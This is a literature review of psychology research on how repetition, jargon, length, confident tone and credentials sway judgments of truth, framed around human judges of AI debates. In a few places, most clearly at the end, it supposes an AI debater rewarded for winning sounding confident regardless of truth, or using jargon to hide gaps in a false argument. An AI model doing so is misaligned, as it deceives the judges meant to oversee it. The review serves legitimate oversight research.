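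Among the 296 participants in the new study, repetition raised the ratings of conspiracy theories by 0.08 points and those of matched trivia by 0.15. The gap was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06), so most of the fourfold difference probably came from plausibility. Some of it may still be real, because Bowes and Fazio calculate that their study had only a 41% chance of detecting a gap of this size, and an exploratory analysis of individual ratings found a small significant one. Bowes and Fazio deliberately used false and mostly implausible trivia, whose ratings rose much less than the 0.62 points that a single showing added in Hassan and Barber's second experiment. The studies differed in other ways, but this is what we would expect if claims further from the middle have less room to move.

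Ye and colleagues' figures for true, false and unverifiable statements look more relevant to debate, where judges cannot verify superhuman claims. The effect was slightly smaller for unverifiable statements than for the others, but none of the differences was statistically significant, and the estimate for unverifiable statements comes from only 12 effect sizes. Even a precise estimate would not show whether people are more affected by claims they cannot verify, because the categories describe the statements and not what the participants knew. An obscure fact about Malaysia or the glabella is true and can be checked in a reference book, but participants cannot verify it from what they know. Most of the statements that Ye and colleagues count as true or false are probably of this kind.

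The unverifiable statements, by contrast, were mainly opinions and meaningless sentences. *That's just like, your opinion, man* turned statements of fact into opinions such as "The refrigerator was the greatest invention of the 1700s". When participants first sorted statements by topic, repetition made the opinions seem truer too. But when participants first labelled each statement as a fact or an opinion, repetition made non-political opinions seem less true if people had labelled them as opinions, and it had no detectable effect on political ones. People may therefore treat matters of taste differently from facts they don't know. Superhuman claims are either true or false, so Ye and colleagues' figure of 0.31 gives little guidance on how fluency affects them.

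The same article explains why even a small effect can matter for ambiguous claims. It treats 0.2 of a point on a seven-point scale as the smallest effect worth detecting, partly because a change of that size could move a statement from the middle of the scale to the "truthful" side. People would remain unconvinced by a statement with an average rating of 1.5 even if its rating rose by 0.2.

### Ambiguous, unfamiliar and partly familiar claims

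A judge may be unable to verify a claim without finding it ambiguous. The most ambiguous example in Bowes and Fazio's published pairs is the theory that a conspiracy killed President Kennedy, which averaged 3.02 on their six-point scale. Many people have heard this theory dozens of times and still cannot decide whether to believe it.

An average near the middle can also come from people who disagree. If half of a group were certain there was a conspiracy and the other half were certain there was not, nobody would find the claim ambiguous, and a push of 0.4 would change few minds. The 2019 experiment had this weakness because it sorted statements by how many people believed them, not by how strongly each participant did. In the log-odds model, the effect of a push depends on each judge's initial belief.

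Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025), in *"Questioning" the truth effect*, used largely unknown claims, such as that the world's largest lithium deposits are in Bolivia. Participants saw each sentence for two and a half seconds before rating old and new ones. Repetition had a large effect (d = 0.87) when the claims appeared as statements, but a much smaller, non-significant effect (d = 0.24) when they appeared as questions throughout ("Are the largest lithium deposits in the world located in Bolivia?"). Later experiments with more participants confirmed that questions reduce the effect but do not remove it. The claims were equally unfamiliar in both forms, so the size of the effect depends on more than what people know. Mattavelli and colleagues suggest that people expect repeated statements to be true, but not repeated questions.

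Unfamiliar claims are often ambiguous, but not always. Few people have read that elephants run faster than cheetahs, but almost everyone can tell that it is false. A true expert claim can also seem obviously false to an outsider because it conflicts with common sense. In the log-odds model, the judge's knowledge then lowers the log-odds of choosing the right side. If it lowers them by 1, the judge is right 27% of the time when both sides are equally fluent, 20% when the wrong side is more fluent and 35% when the right side is. Such a judge cannot verify the claim, but their mistaken belief affects the verdict more than fluency does, and a clearly written case for the truth would help.

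Many claims in a debate will be only partly familiar, with well-known names attached to something new. McLennan (2023), in *How do people assess the truth of partially-familiar claims*, gives the example of someone who reads that the Nile flows northwards and later reads that it is the longest river in Asia. If any increase in ease of processing makes a claim seem truer, the familiar name should make the false claim somewhat more credible.

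McLennan tested this in three online experiments, using trivia claims that between 15% and 85% of an earlier group had called true. In the first, 292 people rated how interesting some claims were. Ten minutes later, they judged whether fully repeated, partly repeated and new claims were true. They called fully repeated claims true 25 percentage points more often than new ones. They called partly repeated claims true no more often than new ones, whether the repeated part was the subject of the sentence or the rest of it.

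After only ten minutes, people might have remembered the original sentence and noticed the change, so the second experiment left nearly three days between the phases. The advantage of fully repeated claims shrank to 15 points, but partly repeated claims still had none. Because people may notice ease mainly by contrast, the third experiment had some participants judge partly repeated claims alongside only fully repeated ones, and others alongside only new ones. This made no difference either. The second and third experiments had 208 participants each, so they could have missed a small effect.

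McLennan argues that these results fit the referential theory better than the fluency account, because reading about the direction of the Nile creates no link in memory between the Nile and Asia. The results are harder to reconcile with Unkelbach and Rom's finding that new statements seem truer when they share references with earlier ones. Perhaps shared references have this effect only when they connect with the rest of the new claim. If so, a debater would gain little by adding familiar names to a false claim, and would do better to repeat the claim itself.

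## How far knowledge protects against repetition

People can dismiss the claim that the earth is a perfect square almost without thinking, but most errors a judge has to catch are less blatant. Many people know that dried plums are prunes, but to reject the statement that a date is a dried plum, they have to remember this fact and notice the conflict. For them the statement is a known falsehood, meaning that it contradicts a fact in their memory. If repetition makes even known falsehoods seem truer, appointing expert judges would protect a debate less than one might hope.

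### Repeating what people know to be false

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, tested this with 40 students. The students rated how interesting they found some trivia statements, then rated the truth of these and of new ones on a six-point scale. Finally, they answered multiple-choice questions about the facts concerned. Fazio and colleagues could therefore class a statement as known in two ways, either because most people in earlier surveys had known the answer or because the student did. The false statements received these average ratings:

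| False statements | New | Repeated | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 2.59 | 2.93 | 0.34 |
| Unknown | 3.92 | 4.13 | 0.21 |

Knowledge lowered the students' average rating of a new falsehood by 1.33 points, about four times as much as repetition raised the rating of a known one. But it did not shrink the effect of repetition, which was if anything slightly larger for known falsehoods. The article's title is therefore easy to misread. Even when students had seen a known falsehood before, their average rating stayed below 3.5, the middle of the scale, so knowledge did protect them from believing it, although repetition still made it seem a little more credible.

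Knowledge neglect is the failure to use relevant knowledge that one has. Fazio and colleagues suggest that it is often a reasonable habit. Searching memory takes effort, whereas a feeling of ease comes immediately and usually points to the right answer, so people sometimes answer without searching.

The experiment had a flaw, which Fazio (2020) corrected in *Repetition increases perceived truth even for known falsehoods*. The students answered the multiple-choice questions after reading the false statements, which could have changed their answers. Suppose a student vaguely remembers that the Pacific is the largest ocean, reads twice that it is the Atlantic, and then picks the Atlantic in the final test. The experimenters would class the fact as unknown, even though the student knew it at the start. The "known" group would probably lose more of these shaky cases among repeated statements than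 among new ones, making the comparison between them unfair. Fazio measured knowledge before the experiment instead, and repeated falsehoods still seemed truer than new ones, even when both contradicted what people knew.

According to a report from Vanderbilt University (2020) on a study by Fazio and Sherry, children use repetition as a sign of truth by the age of five. Knowledge did not protect the five-year-olds, ten-year-olds or adults in that study from this effect.

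### Which comes first, knowledge or fluency

Average ratings cannot show what happens in a single judgment. A student who rates a known falsehood as too likely to be true may have answered without searching their memory, or may have searched and found nothing. To separate these possibilities, Fazio and colleagues ran a second experiment in which people answered "true" or "false". *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models*, a statistical article, reanalyses data from 39 participants, who judged 176 statements, half of them true and half false. Half of the statements were likely to be known, such as that the Pacific is the largest ocean, and the other half were obscure, such as the false statement that Billy the Kid's last name is Garrett. Participants had already seen half of the statements before judging them.

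Fazio and colleagues compared two models of how people reach their answers. Both use the same three probabilities. K is the chance that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, F is the chance that they rely on fluency, and G is the chance that they guess "true" when they do neither.

In the knowledge-first model, people first search their memory. If they find the relevant fact, they answer correctly, and fluency has no effect. If they don't, then with probability F they rely on fluency and answer "true"; otherwise they guess.

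In the fluency-first model, people rely on fluency with probability F before consulting their memory, and then answer "true" regardless of what they know. Otherwise, they search their memory for the fact and guess if they can't find it.

The probability that someone calls a false statement true is therefore:

- knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]
- fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

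In the knowledge-first formula, 1 − K, the probability that the search for the fact fails, multiplies everything else, because people can judge a false statement true only if that search fails. The fluency-first formula does not multiply F, the probability of relying on fluency, by 1 − K, because people who rely on fluency never search for the fact.

Suppose people guess "true" 40% of the time (G = 0.4), and repetition raises F from 0.10 to 0.25. The table shows how often two judges would call a falsehood true. One retrieves the relevant fact 80% of the time, and the other knows nothing relevant.

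| Chance of retrieving the fact | Model | New | Repeated | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Knowledge first | 9.2% | 11.0% | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | Fluency first | 17.2% | 31.0% | 13.8 |
| 0 | Either | 46.0% | 55.0% | 9.0 |

The models make the same prediction for an uninformed judge, who has no knowledge to use before or after fluency. Repetition sways an informed judge about 2 times in 100 if knowledge comes first, and about 14 times in 100 if fluency comes first.

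The fluency-first model also predicts that repetition changes more verdicts on known falsehoods than on unknown ones, because fluency can only change an answer that would otherwise have been "false", and an informed judge gives more of those answers. So the model does not support the idea that people are most exposed on matters they know nothing about. It would also limit how much expertise can protect a judge. With F at 0.25, even a judge who found the right fact every time they looked would accept a quarter of repeated falsehoods, because a quarter of the time they would not look.

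Only false statements can show which model is right. When a statement is true, knowledge and fluency both lead to the answer "true", so their order makes no difference and the models predict the same answers.

Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, show that the effect of repetition on accuracy depends on whether people use knowledge or fluency first. Accuracy here is the percentage of true statements that people call true minus the percentage of false statements that they call true. In the knowledge-first model, this gap always equals K, the probability that people know the answer. Repetition makes them say "true" more often, but by the same amount for truths and falsehoods, which psychologists call a response bias. In the fluency-first model, the gap is (1 − F) × K, where F is the probability that people rely on fluency. If K is 0.8, raising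 F from 0.10 to 0.25 shrinks the gap from 72 percentage points to 60.

The difference matters in practice because a supervisor who knew that a judge had a response bias could correct for it, for example by demanding stronger evidence before accepting a claim. If repetition instead makes judges worse at telling truth from falsehood, a stricter standard can only reduce the number of false claims they accept by making them reject more true ones.

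Both models assume that a person either finds the fact or does not, but knowledge may be a matter of degree. It is treated that way in the threshold model in which Aktepe and Heck found that repetition had a constant effect. Such models come from signal detection theory, which Unkelbach used in 2007 to describe the truth effect as a response bias. Schmidt and Heck point out that the 2007 article did not test how well its model fitted.

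A constant push gives predictions between those of the other two models. In the example, repetition adds 0.36 to the log-odds of a "true" answer for the uninformed judge. For the informed judge, it would add the same 0.36 under a constant push, 0.20 under the knowledge-first model, and 0.77 under the fluency-first model.

Fazio and colleagues compared only the knowledge-first and fluency-first models. The fluency-first model fitted their data well and the knowledge-first model did not, so they concluded that people sometimes rely on fluency even when they have the knowledge to reject a statement.

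### How hard it is to recognise a falsehood

That conclusion depends on Fazio and colleagues' decision to give K the same value for true and false statements, which assumes that people recognise a familiar truth and a contradiction of it equally well. Schmidt and Heck doubt this. Hardly anyone would believe that the Mediterranean is the largest ocean on earth, but more people would believe it of the Atlantic, even though knowing that the Pacific is the largest is enough to reject both statements.

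Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, argue that falsehoods are in general harder to recognise than truths. Their example is the true statement that nocturnal desert animals sleep during the day. It closely matches what a person has stored in memory, so reading it helps them remember the fact. The false version, that these animals sleep at night, matches less closely and so is a worse reminder. Even someone who remembers the fact still has to notice that the sentence contradicts it.

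When Schmidt and Heck allowed K to differ between true and false statements, the knowledge-first model also fitted the 2015 data well. They estimated from this version that participants had retrieved the relevant fact for 68% of well-known truths but only 26% of well-known falsehoods (95% CI 5% to 48%). With K at 0.26 and the same F and G as in the example, the model predicts that repetition would add about 7 "true" answers per 100 for well-known falsehoods, compared with 9 for unknown statements. If the estimates are right, the data could look as though fluency had overridden people's knowledge when they had often failed to recall it.

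The final multiple-choice test would not have revealed this. It showed people the right answer beside the wrong one, which Shechter and Klauer argue makes the fact easier to recall than seeing a false statement alone. Classifying statements by survey was also lenient. A statement counted as known to be false if 60% of an earlier group had answered correctly, so many people may never have known the fact.

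Both explanations involve knowledge neglect, the failure to use something one knows, but they suggest different remedies. If people search for the fact but fail to find it, a reminder should be enough, and in a debate the opponent can supply one. If people answer before they search, a reminder will help only if it also makes them stop and think.

Schmidt and Heck also found that the original knowledge-first model does not give unique estimates of F and G. Once the search for knowledge has failed, relying on fluency and guessing "true" produce the same answer. Many combinations of F and G therefore fit the data equally well, and fitting the model repeatedly to the same answers gives different estimates. Schmidt and Heck solved this by setting F to zero for new statements, so that F for repeated statements measures only what repetition adds.

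Shechter and Klauer made similar repairs and then fitted both models to seven data sets from six earlier articles. Neither model fitted clearly better overall. Fazio and Sherry's study of children and adults favoured the fluency-first model, while the 2019 experiment with statements ranging from absurd to obvious favoured the knowledge-first one. The data therefore could not establish which comes first, although researchers had taken them as evidence that fluency does.

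### Experiments designed to separate the models

Shechter and Klauer therefore ran two preregistered experiments with 324 participants in total. For one, they prepared 120 sets of three statements on the same topic: a truth, a plausible falsehood and an implausible falsehood. Its 198 participants rated how interesting 60 statements were, then judged 120 statements as "true" or "false". Almost everyone should know that the implausible falsehoods are false. If people rely on fluency before knowledge, repetition should add at least as many "true" answers for these statements as for the others.

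Repetition had less effect on implausible falsehoods (d = 0.17) than on plausible ones (d = 0.25) or truths (d = 0.37). The knowledge-first model fitted the answers well, but the fluency-first model fitted them badly, even in a version that let implausible falsehoods feel less fluent and gain less fluency from repetition.

This is strong evidence against the fluency-first model, but weaker evidence for the knowledge-first one, because a constant push, which Shechter and Klauer did not test, would also change few answers about such statements. Knowledge also did not protect people completely, since the effect on implausible falsehoods was small but still statistically significant (p = 0.021). Shechter and Klauer also caution that people who see a list containing such obvious falsehoods may guess what the researchers are looking for.

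Their other experiment avoided this problem by keeping the statements the same and varying how easily people could recall the relevant fact. Before judging whether a helicopter is an aeroplane without an engine, for example, some participants read that helicopters require fuel while gliders do not. Others read a sentence on an unrelated topic. Both kinds of sentence stayed on the screen with the statement.

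The helpful sentences made the 126 German students much better at telling truths from falsehoods, but did not detectably change the size of the repetition effect. The knowledge-first model again fitted better than the fluency-first model, but both fitted poorly this time. Repetition had a clear effect on truths (d = 0.50) and a smaller, non-significant one on falsehoods (d = 0.14), whereas both models predict a larger effect on falsehoods.

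This experiment is closer to a debate than the others are, because debaters also give the judge relevant facts. It suggests that a good reminder greatly improves verdicts without removing whatever influence repetition has. This is roughly what we would expect if knowledge and fluency contributed separately to the verdict.

Schmidt and Heck's own experiments gave the fluency-first model more support. In three online experiments, 170, 208 and 240 German speakers rated their interest in 36 trivia statements and then judged 72 statements "true" or "false". People in an earlier study had judged half of the statements correctly 89% of the time and the other, more obscure half 52% of the time, which is little better than guessing.

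Schmidt and Heck told some participants that 70% of the statements were true and others that only 30% were (75% and 25% in the final experiment). This information should change how people guess without changing what they know, so it gives the models more to explain. In the last two experiments, participants also earned money for correct answers, up to one and a half times their basic fee in the final experiment.

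Averaging the six groups equally gives these results:

| Statements | New, called true | Repeated, called true | Increase in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known truths | 76.6% | 81.0% | 0.26 |
| Well-known falsehoods | 21.0% | 30.6% | 0.50 |
| Obscure truths | 52.6% | 61.1% | 0.35 |
| Obscure falsehoods | 41.3% | 50.8% | 0.38 |

Repetition added between 9 and 10 "true" answers per 100 for falsehoods, whether they were well known or obscure. As in the 2015 study, knowledge lowered belief but did not shrink the effect of repetition. The fluency-first model predicts a larger increase for well-known falsehoods than for obscure ones, and the knowledge-first model predicts a smaller one, so the averages fall between the two predictions. In log-odds, the average increase was about the same for well-known statements (0.38) as for obscure ones (0.36), as expected if repetition adds the same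 amount to every statement. But the increase was nearly twice as large for well-known falsehoods as for well-known truths, which fits the fluency-first model better.

Repetition also made people slightly worse at telling truth from falsehood. For well-known statements, the gap between the shares of truths and falsehoods that people called true fell from 56 percentage points to 50. For obscure statements, the gap was already small, and it fell from 11 points to 10.

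In the same averages, being true raised the share of "true" answers to well-known statements by 53 percentage points, and being repeated raised it by 7. For obscure statements, the increases were 11 and 9 points. A single earlier reading had about the same effect on both kinds of statement, but compared with the effect of truth, it mattered almost as much when people knew next to nothing and far less when they were well informed.

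Schmidt and Heck's formal comparison was less decisive than Shechter and Klauer's. When they pooled everyone's answers, the fluency-first model did best in all three experiments. The original knowledge-first model failed in the last two, but a revised version that estimates knowledge separately for true and false statements did not. When they used a method that allows for differences between individuals, the revised version did best in the first two experiments and the fluency-first model did best in the third. Schmidt and Heck could not revise the fluency-first model in the same way, because in that model the data cannot separate unequal knowledge from the effect of fluency. They cautiously conclude that repetition affects people even when they have the relevant knowledge, but they do not rule out the revised knowledge-first model.

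They also doubt that F measures fluency. In the second experiment, the fluency-first model put F for repeated statements at 0.05 among people who expected mostly falsehoods and 0.22 among people who expected mostly truths. In the third, the figures were 0.08 and 0.26. Telling people that most statements are true cannot make a repeated sentence easier to read, so F may include other effects of repetition, such as recognising a statement. Or people may give ease more weight when they expect mostly truths, which would fit the evidence that they learn what ease means.

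It may not make sense to ask whether knowledge or fluency comes first. In Unkelbach and Rom's referential theory, they are not separate steps, because knowing a fact and having read a statement both affect the same network of memories. Shechter and Klauer think the theory explains why repetition makes implausible falsehoods only slightly more believable: the memories these statements call up don't fit together, however many there are.

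### Knowing a field and knowing a fact

All these experiments concern particular facts. A person who knows that dried plums are prunes can reject the claim about dates. Expert judges often lack the specific fact they need. A cancer specialist who reads a false claim about a trial they have never heard of may find the claim surprising or hard to reconcile with other results, but they cannot remember that it is false.

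Older studies of expertise tended to blur the distinction between knowing about a subject and knowing whether a specific claim about it is true. Srull in 1983, Arkes and colleagues in 1989 and Boehm in 1994 examined whether people who know more about a subject are less susceptible to repetition, and the results were mixed. Parks and Toth's 2006 study shows why such results are hard to interpret. They compared claims about familiar brands, such as Chapstick, with claims about unfamiliar ones, such as Raven's, but the claims were obscure in both cases. Familiarity with a brand gave people a sense of knowing the subject, but not the knowledge they needed to judge the claims. For example, someone who has used Chapstick for years is unlikely to know whether it contains seven per cent wax, as one claim said.

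Political and scientific commitments do not replace this knowledge either. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* found that people who accept climate science still judged sceptical claims truer when they had encountered them before. Accepting the scientific consensus gives people a general reason to distrust such claims but not necessarily the facts that refute them, and they may not think of that general reason when judging a particular sentence.

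A judge who knows the field but not the exact fact can still do better than a layperson, because a sense of what is plausible makes them less likely to believe a false claim. Repetition then has to outweigh the claim's implausibility. But people often fail to use their knowledge even in experiments with known facts, which are the most favourable case because recalling one fact is enough to refute the statement.

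### Age and ability

Some people may use their knowledge more reliably than others. Zajdler and Schnuerch say that people are susceptible to the truth effect throughout their lives, but older adults seem to resist it when they know the relevant fact. In two experiments by Brashier and colleagues, published in 2017, repetition made students more likely to believe that the leopard is the fastest land animal, even if they knew that it is the cheetah. Repetition did not affect how people aged 66 to 83 judged claims they knew to be false.

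Older people often have more general knowledge than students, but that alone cannot explain the result, because the researchers checked which facts each person knew. The older participants may have known these facts more firmly or been more inclined to consult their memory. Schmidt and Heck note that the pattern fits the knowledge-first model rather than the fluency-first one. They suggest that different people may follow different models, in which case the average could favour either model, depending on who takes part. The studies were small, with about forty people per age group in each experiment, so they are weak evidence for choosing older judges. In related experiments, students who rated the truth of statements when they first read them also resisted repetition of known falsehoods, so this resistance is not limited to older people.

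General ability appears to matter less. De keersmaecker and colleagues reported in 2020 that the truth effect did not depend on people's intelligence or thinking style. Shechter and Klauer tested whether participants in their online experiment stop to question a tempting wrong answer, but dropped the test from the next experiment because it was uninformative.

Most people judge repeated statements truer than new ones, but when psychologists reanalysed eight data sets, they found that in five of them some people reliably did the opposite. These people would not necessarily make better judges, because someone who distrusts every repeated claim still lets repetition affect their verdict, and will turn against an honest debater who has to make the same point twice.

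## How polish, length and jargon differ from fluency

Repetition and print colour are easy to vary in experiments, but AI debaters' arguments are more likely to differ in length, use of technical terms and how certain they sound. In everyday English, people might call a long, technical or confident argument fluent, but some of these features reduce processing fluency.

A presentation cue can influence a judge without making the text easier to read, because people draw conclusions from it about the author or the argument. They may assume that someone who uses technical terms knows the field, or that someone who never hedges has good reasons.

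| Cue | Likely effect on ease of reading | What a judge may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Polish (clear sentences, tidy layout) | Easier | The author is careful and competent |
| Length | More work overall | The author made an effort or has a lot of evidence |
| Jargon | Harder | The author is an expert, or the unfamiliar term explains something |
| Confident tone | Little change | The author is competent |

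Jargon makes an argument harder to read, which reduces belief, but judges also draw inferences from it that increase belief. If a judge favours an argument because of its jargon, ease cannot be the reason. Polish increases belief both by making an argument easier to read and through what judges infer from it, so an experiment in which polished arguments win cannot show that ease was responsible.

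Brashier and Marsh describe experiments in which people more often accepted a claim when a related photograph appeared beside it, although the photograph didn't show that the claim was true. For example, people were more likely to accept that Persia had the first windmills when they saw a photograph of a windmill. The photograph might have made the claim easier to process, but Brashier and Marsh attribute the effect to people's experience that what they see is usually real.

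### Why jargon can satisfy readers it confuses

Research on jargon long seemed contradictory. Cognitive psychologists found that it made explanations more satisfying, while science communication researchers found that it made them harder to understand. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) confirmed both findings in nine experiments with 6,698 people.

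One experiment used circular explanations, which restate what they are meant to explain. For example, participants read that some sweets spark when crushed because crushing them can result in visible light. Other versions included jargon about colliding charged leptons and electromagnetic waves, either as extra text or in place of ordinary words. Another experiment used complete explanations, which described each step from the crushed sugar through static electricity to the light. The table shows by how many points jargon changed the average ratings.

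| Explanation | Jargon | Satisfaction | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | Added | +0.68 | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Circular | Replacing ordinary words | +0.40 | −0.48 |
| Complete | Added | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.55 |
| Complete | Replacing ordinary words | −0.39 | −0.83 |

Jargon made explanations more satisfying only when they were circular, and it never made them easier to understand. In the second row, people preferred the version they found harder to follow, whereas fluency would have led them to prefer the easier one.

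Cruz and Lombrozo propose that laypeople can tell when a circular explanation leaves something out, but assume that any impressive term in it covers the missing step. In later experiments, participants did report fewer gaps in circular explanations that contained jargon, and this accounted for some or all of the gain in satisfaction. Invented words such as "dryholysis" worked too, so participants cannot have been learning anything from the terms. Jargon made the source seem more expert for both circular and complete explanations, but it did not make the complete ones more satisfying.

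Someone who reads about "base excision repair mechanisms" can reasonably assume that specialists know what these are and how they work. The assumption is wrong when nobody has that knowledge, but a reader who doesn't know the term can't tell when this is the case.

Finding an explanation satisfying is also different from believing it, and jargon can make people harder to persuade. In an experiment with 650 people, *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (2019) found that jargon made information about new technologies harder to process, which led readers to resist the message more, see more risk and support the technologies less. Defining the terms may not help, since *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* found that jargon disrupted reading even when the text defined it. In a survey of 1,192 people for *Jargon avoidance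 in the public communication of science*, readers thought authors who avoided jargon had more integrity and benevolence, and ease of processing partly explained the link between jargon and credibility.

These results fit the fluency account, while Cruz and Lombrozo's results for circular explanations do not. Jargon probably both hurts a text by making it harder to read and helps it by making the writer seem expert. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on what the text would be like without the jargon. If this is also true of debates, jargon helps most when it hides a gap in the argument, so a debater defending a false answer would often gain more from it than an honest opponent with a complete explanation.

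Courtroom research is less clear. According to the University of Florida's *Legal jargon increases guilty verdicts, reduces trust in judicial system*, Olivia Bullock's team asked more than 1,000 people to imagine serving on a jury. Those who read testimony full of legal jargon voted guilty more often and trusted the judicial system less. Temple Law School's *You Mean He Ran Away From the Car?* describes what appears to be the same experiment, which involved a fraud case. One version of an expert's testimony used terms such as "fraudulent conveyances", and the other used ordinary words. Jurors might vote guilty because they believe the expert or because the jargon makes the defendant's conduct sound worse, so the result does not show whether jargon made the testimony more credible.

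### Whether experts are less impressed

Repetition seems to influence people who know the relevant facts about as much as people who don't, but several experiments found that technical decoration impresses experts less than non-experts.

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of research from two published abstracts, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about the job prospects of former prisoners. For each participant, one abstract, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence. It said that the researchers had developed a mathematical model of "sequential effects", and gave an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for. The table shows how much higher participants rated the abstract with the equation, on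 a scale from 0 to 100.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

Only the last two figures differ significantly from zero, and the medical group is too small to support any conclusion. Experience of reading research did not help, since people who had read more than 100 research reports were at least as impressed as those who had read between 10 and 100. Something more specific probably protected the scientists, such as being able to see that the equation was unrelated to the abstract. Eriksson did not test this, and people who choose scientific degrees may differ in other ways. The equation also made the abstract longer, so some of its advantage may have come from length.

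Neuroscience has a similar appeal. In 2008 Weisberg and colleagues gave people short explanations of psychological findings, such as the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to overestimate how many other people know a fact that we know. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. The bad one was only that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. Some versions also mentioned brain scans pointing to frontal lobe circuitry, which explained nothing further.

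Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, summarise the original experiments. Adding irrelevant neuroscience improved ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and, despite a few months of teaching, among 22 students in a neuroscience class. It did not improve them among 48 experts, who rated good explanations lower when they contained it.

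Väth and colleagues then ran their own preregistered version online, collecting 1,624 ratings from 430 people at six levels of expertise, from those who had not finished high school to senior neuroscientists. Good explanations received higher ratings than bad ones, and irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. Their published estimates let us calculate the effect of irrelevant neuroscience at each level, in log-odds of giving a higher rating instead of a lower one.

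| Expertise | Effect of irrelevant neuroscience | Effect of a good explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | +1.01 | +0.70 |
| High school diploma | +0.70 | +0.70 |
| University degree | +0.39 | +0.70 |
| Degree in natural sciences | +0.09 | +0.70 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | −0.22 | +0.70 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | −0.53 | +0.70 |

Among people with only a high school diploma, a sentence about brain scans mattered as much as the quality of the explanation. Among the 37 people without a diploma, the sentence mattered more than the quality. This is close to dominance in the sense used here, but the sentence outweighed the quality of an explanation, not the truth of a claim.

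The figures are smoother than the data because the statistical model assumes that each step in expertise changes the effect of neuroscience by the same amount, so it cannot show a sudden change at any level. The model also assumes that quality mattered equally to everyone, because Väth and colleagues found no significant sign that experts were better than laypeople at telling good explanations from bad. That is surprising given an earlier study they cite, in which experts rated good explanations more than two points above bad ones on average. In their own data, expertise seems to have made people less impressed by the neuroscience without making them noticeably better at judging the explanation.

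A difference in the size of an effect can depend on the scale used to measure it, as with repetition and uncertain claims, but changing the scale cannot turn a gain into a loss. If the estimates are right, the change in direction therefore shows that experts really do respond differently to irrelevant neuroscience. This means the claim that people rely on presentation most when they cannot verify the content is better supported for this kind of technical decoration than for fluency itself.

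The effect on laypeople may still be too small to decide many verdicts. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments, which found an average effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation. After outliers were removed, the estimated effect was 0.28 on how satisfying, good or understandable people found the material, but only 0.09 on whether it convinced them. The meta-analysts thought of this comparison after seeing the data, so it needs confirmation. But the effect on whether people were convinced is more relevant to debate judges, because they have to decide which side is right.

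Irrelevant neuroscience does not always impress people with some scientific training. Over the years, Väth's group also had 887 biology and biochemistry students each rate one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while the bad one stayed near zero either way. The pattern became stable only after about 400 students, and the online study found large differences between explanations of different phenomena, so smaller experiments with a single example could easily mislead.

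### Credentials in the courtroom

A judge who cannot follow the evidence may also consider who is presenting it. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed 54 mock jurors an hour-long video of an invented civil trial. The plaintiff said that exposure at work to industrial chemicals called PCBs had given him cancer. Each side called one scientist, and the jurors had to decide whether PCBs had caused the illness.

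Cooper and colleagues varied the language and credentials of the plaintiff's expert. He spoke either plainly, saying for instance that PCBs caused liver disease, or technically, using words such as "hepatomegalocytosis". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the two versions conveyed the same information. The expert's credentials were either outstanding, with degrees from famous universities and 45 articles on cancer, or more modest. The defence expert always spoke technically and had distinguished credentials.

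When the plaintiff's expert spoke technically, 91% of jurors found for the plaintiff if his credentials were outstanding and 64% if they were modest. When he spoke plainly, 64% did so if his credentials were outstanding and 83% if they were modest, but this difference was not significant. Cooper and colleagues concluded that jurors turn to credentials when they cannot assess the content.

This result is fragile. The group sizes imply that the first comparison was between 11 of 12 jurors and 10 of 16. Cooper and colleagues report a p-value of 0.001 from Fisher's exact test, but the same test on these counts gives about 0.18. Other measures support their finding better. When the testimony was technical, jurors' average estimate of the probability that PCBs had caused the cancer was 96% if the expert had outstanding credentials and 49% if he had modest ones. But the jurors watched the video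 in 19 small groups, and people who watch together may influence one another even without speaking. The video also left out cross-examination, the part of a trial most like a debate.

Credentials belong to the source of a claim, not its wording. Two copies of the same AI model have the same credentials, so judges cannot use them to choose between the copies, but they can still treat the more technical argument as the more expert one. In Cooper and colleagues' experiment, technical language seemed to help only the expert with outstanding credentials, so jargon may be less effective when nothing else suggests that the author is an expert.

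### Long and confident answers from AI systems

AI systems can easily produce long explanations. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites evidence that people prefer longer explanations, explanations with more causes, and even explanations that merely name the phenomenon. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) tested whether irrelevant neuroscience is appealing only because it makes explanations longer. Among 322 participants, length and neuroscience independently made explanations more satisfying.

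A longer text takes more work to read, so ease of reading is unlikely to explain why someone would prefer it. Readers may see length as a sign of effort, or count arguments instead of weighing them. Length can also be informative, because a debater with more evidence needs more room to present it. To isolate length as a presentation cue, an experimenter has to add words without adding evidence.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked participants to read an AI system's explanation of its answer and estimate how likely the answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers, although the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Participants became better at judging which answers to trust when the explanations expressed uncertainty in line with the model's internal confidence.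 A confident tone is therefore a useful cue when it matches that internal confidence, but a debater rewarded in training for winning has a reason to sound confident whether or not it is right.

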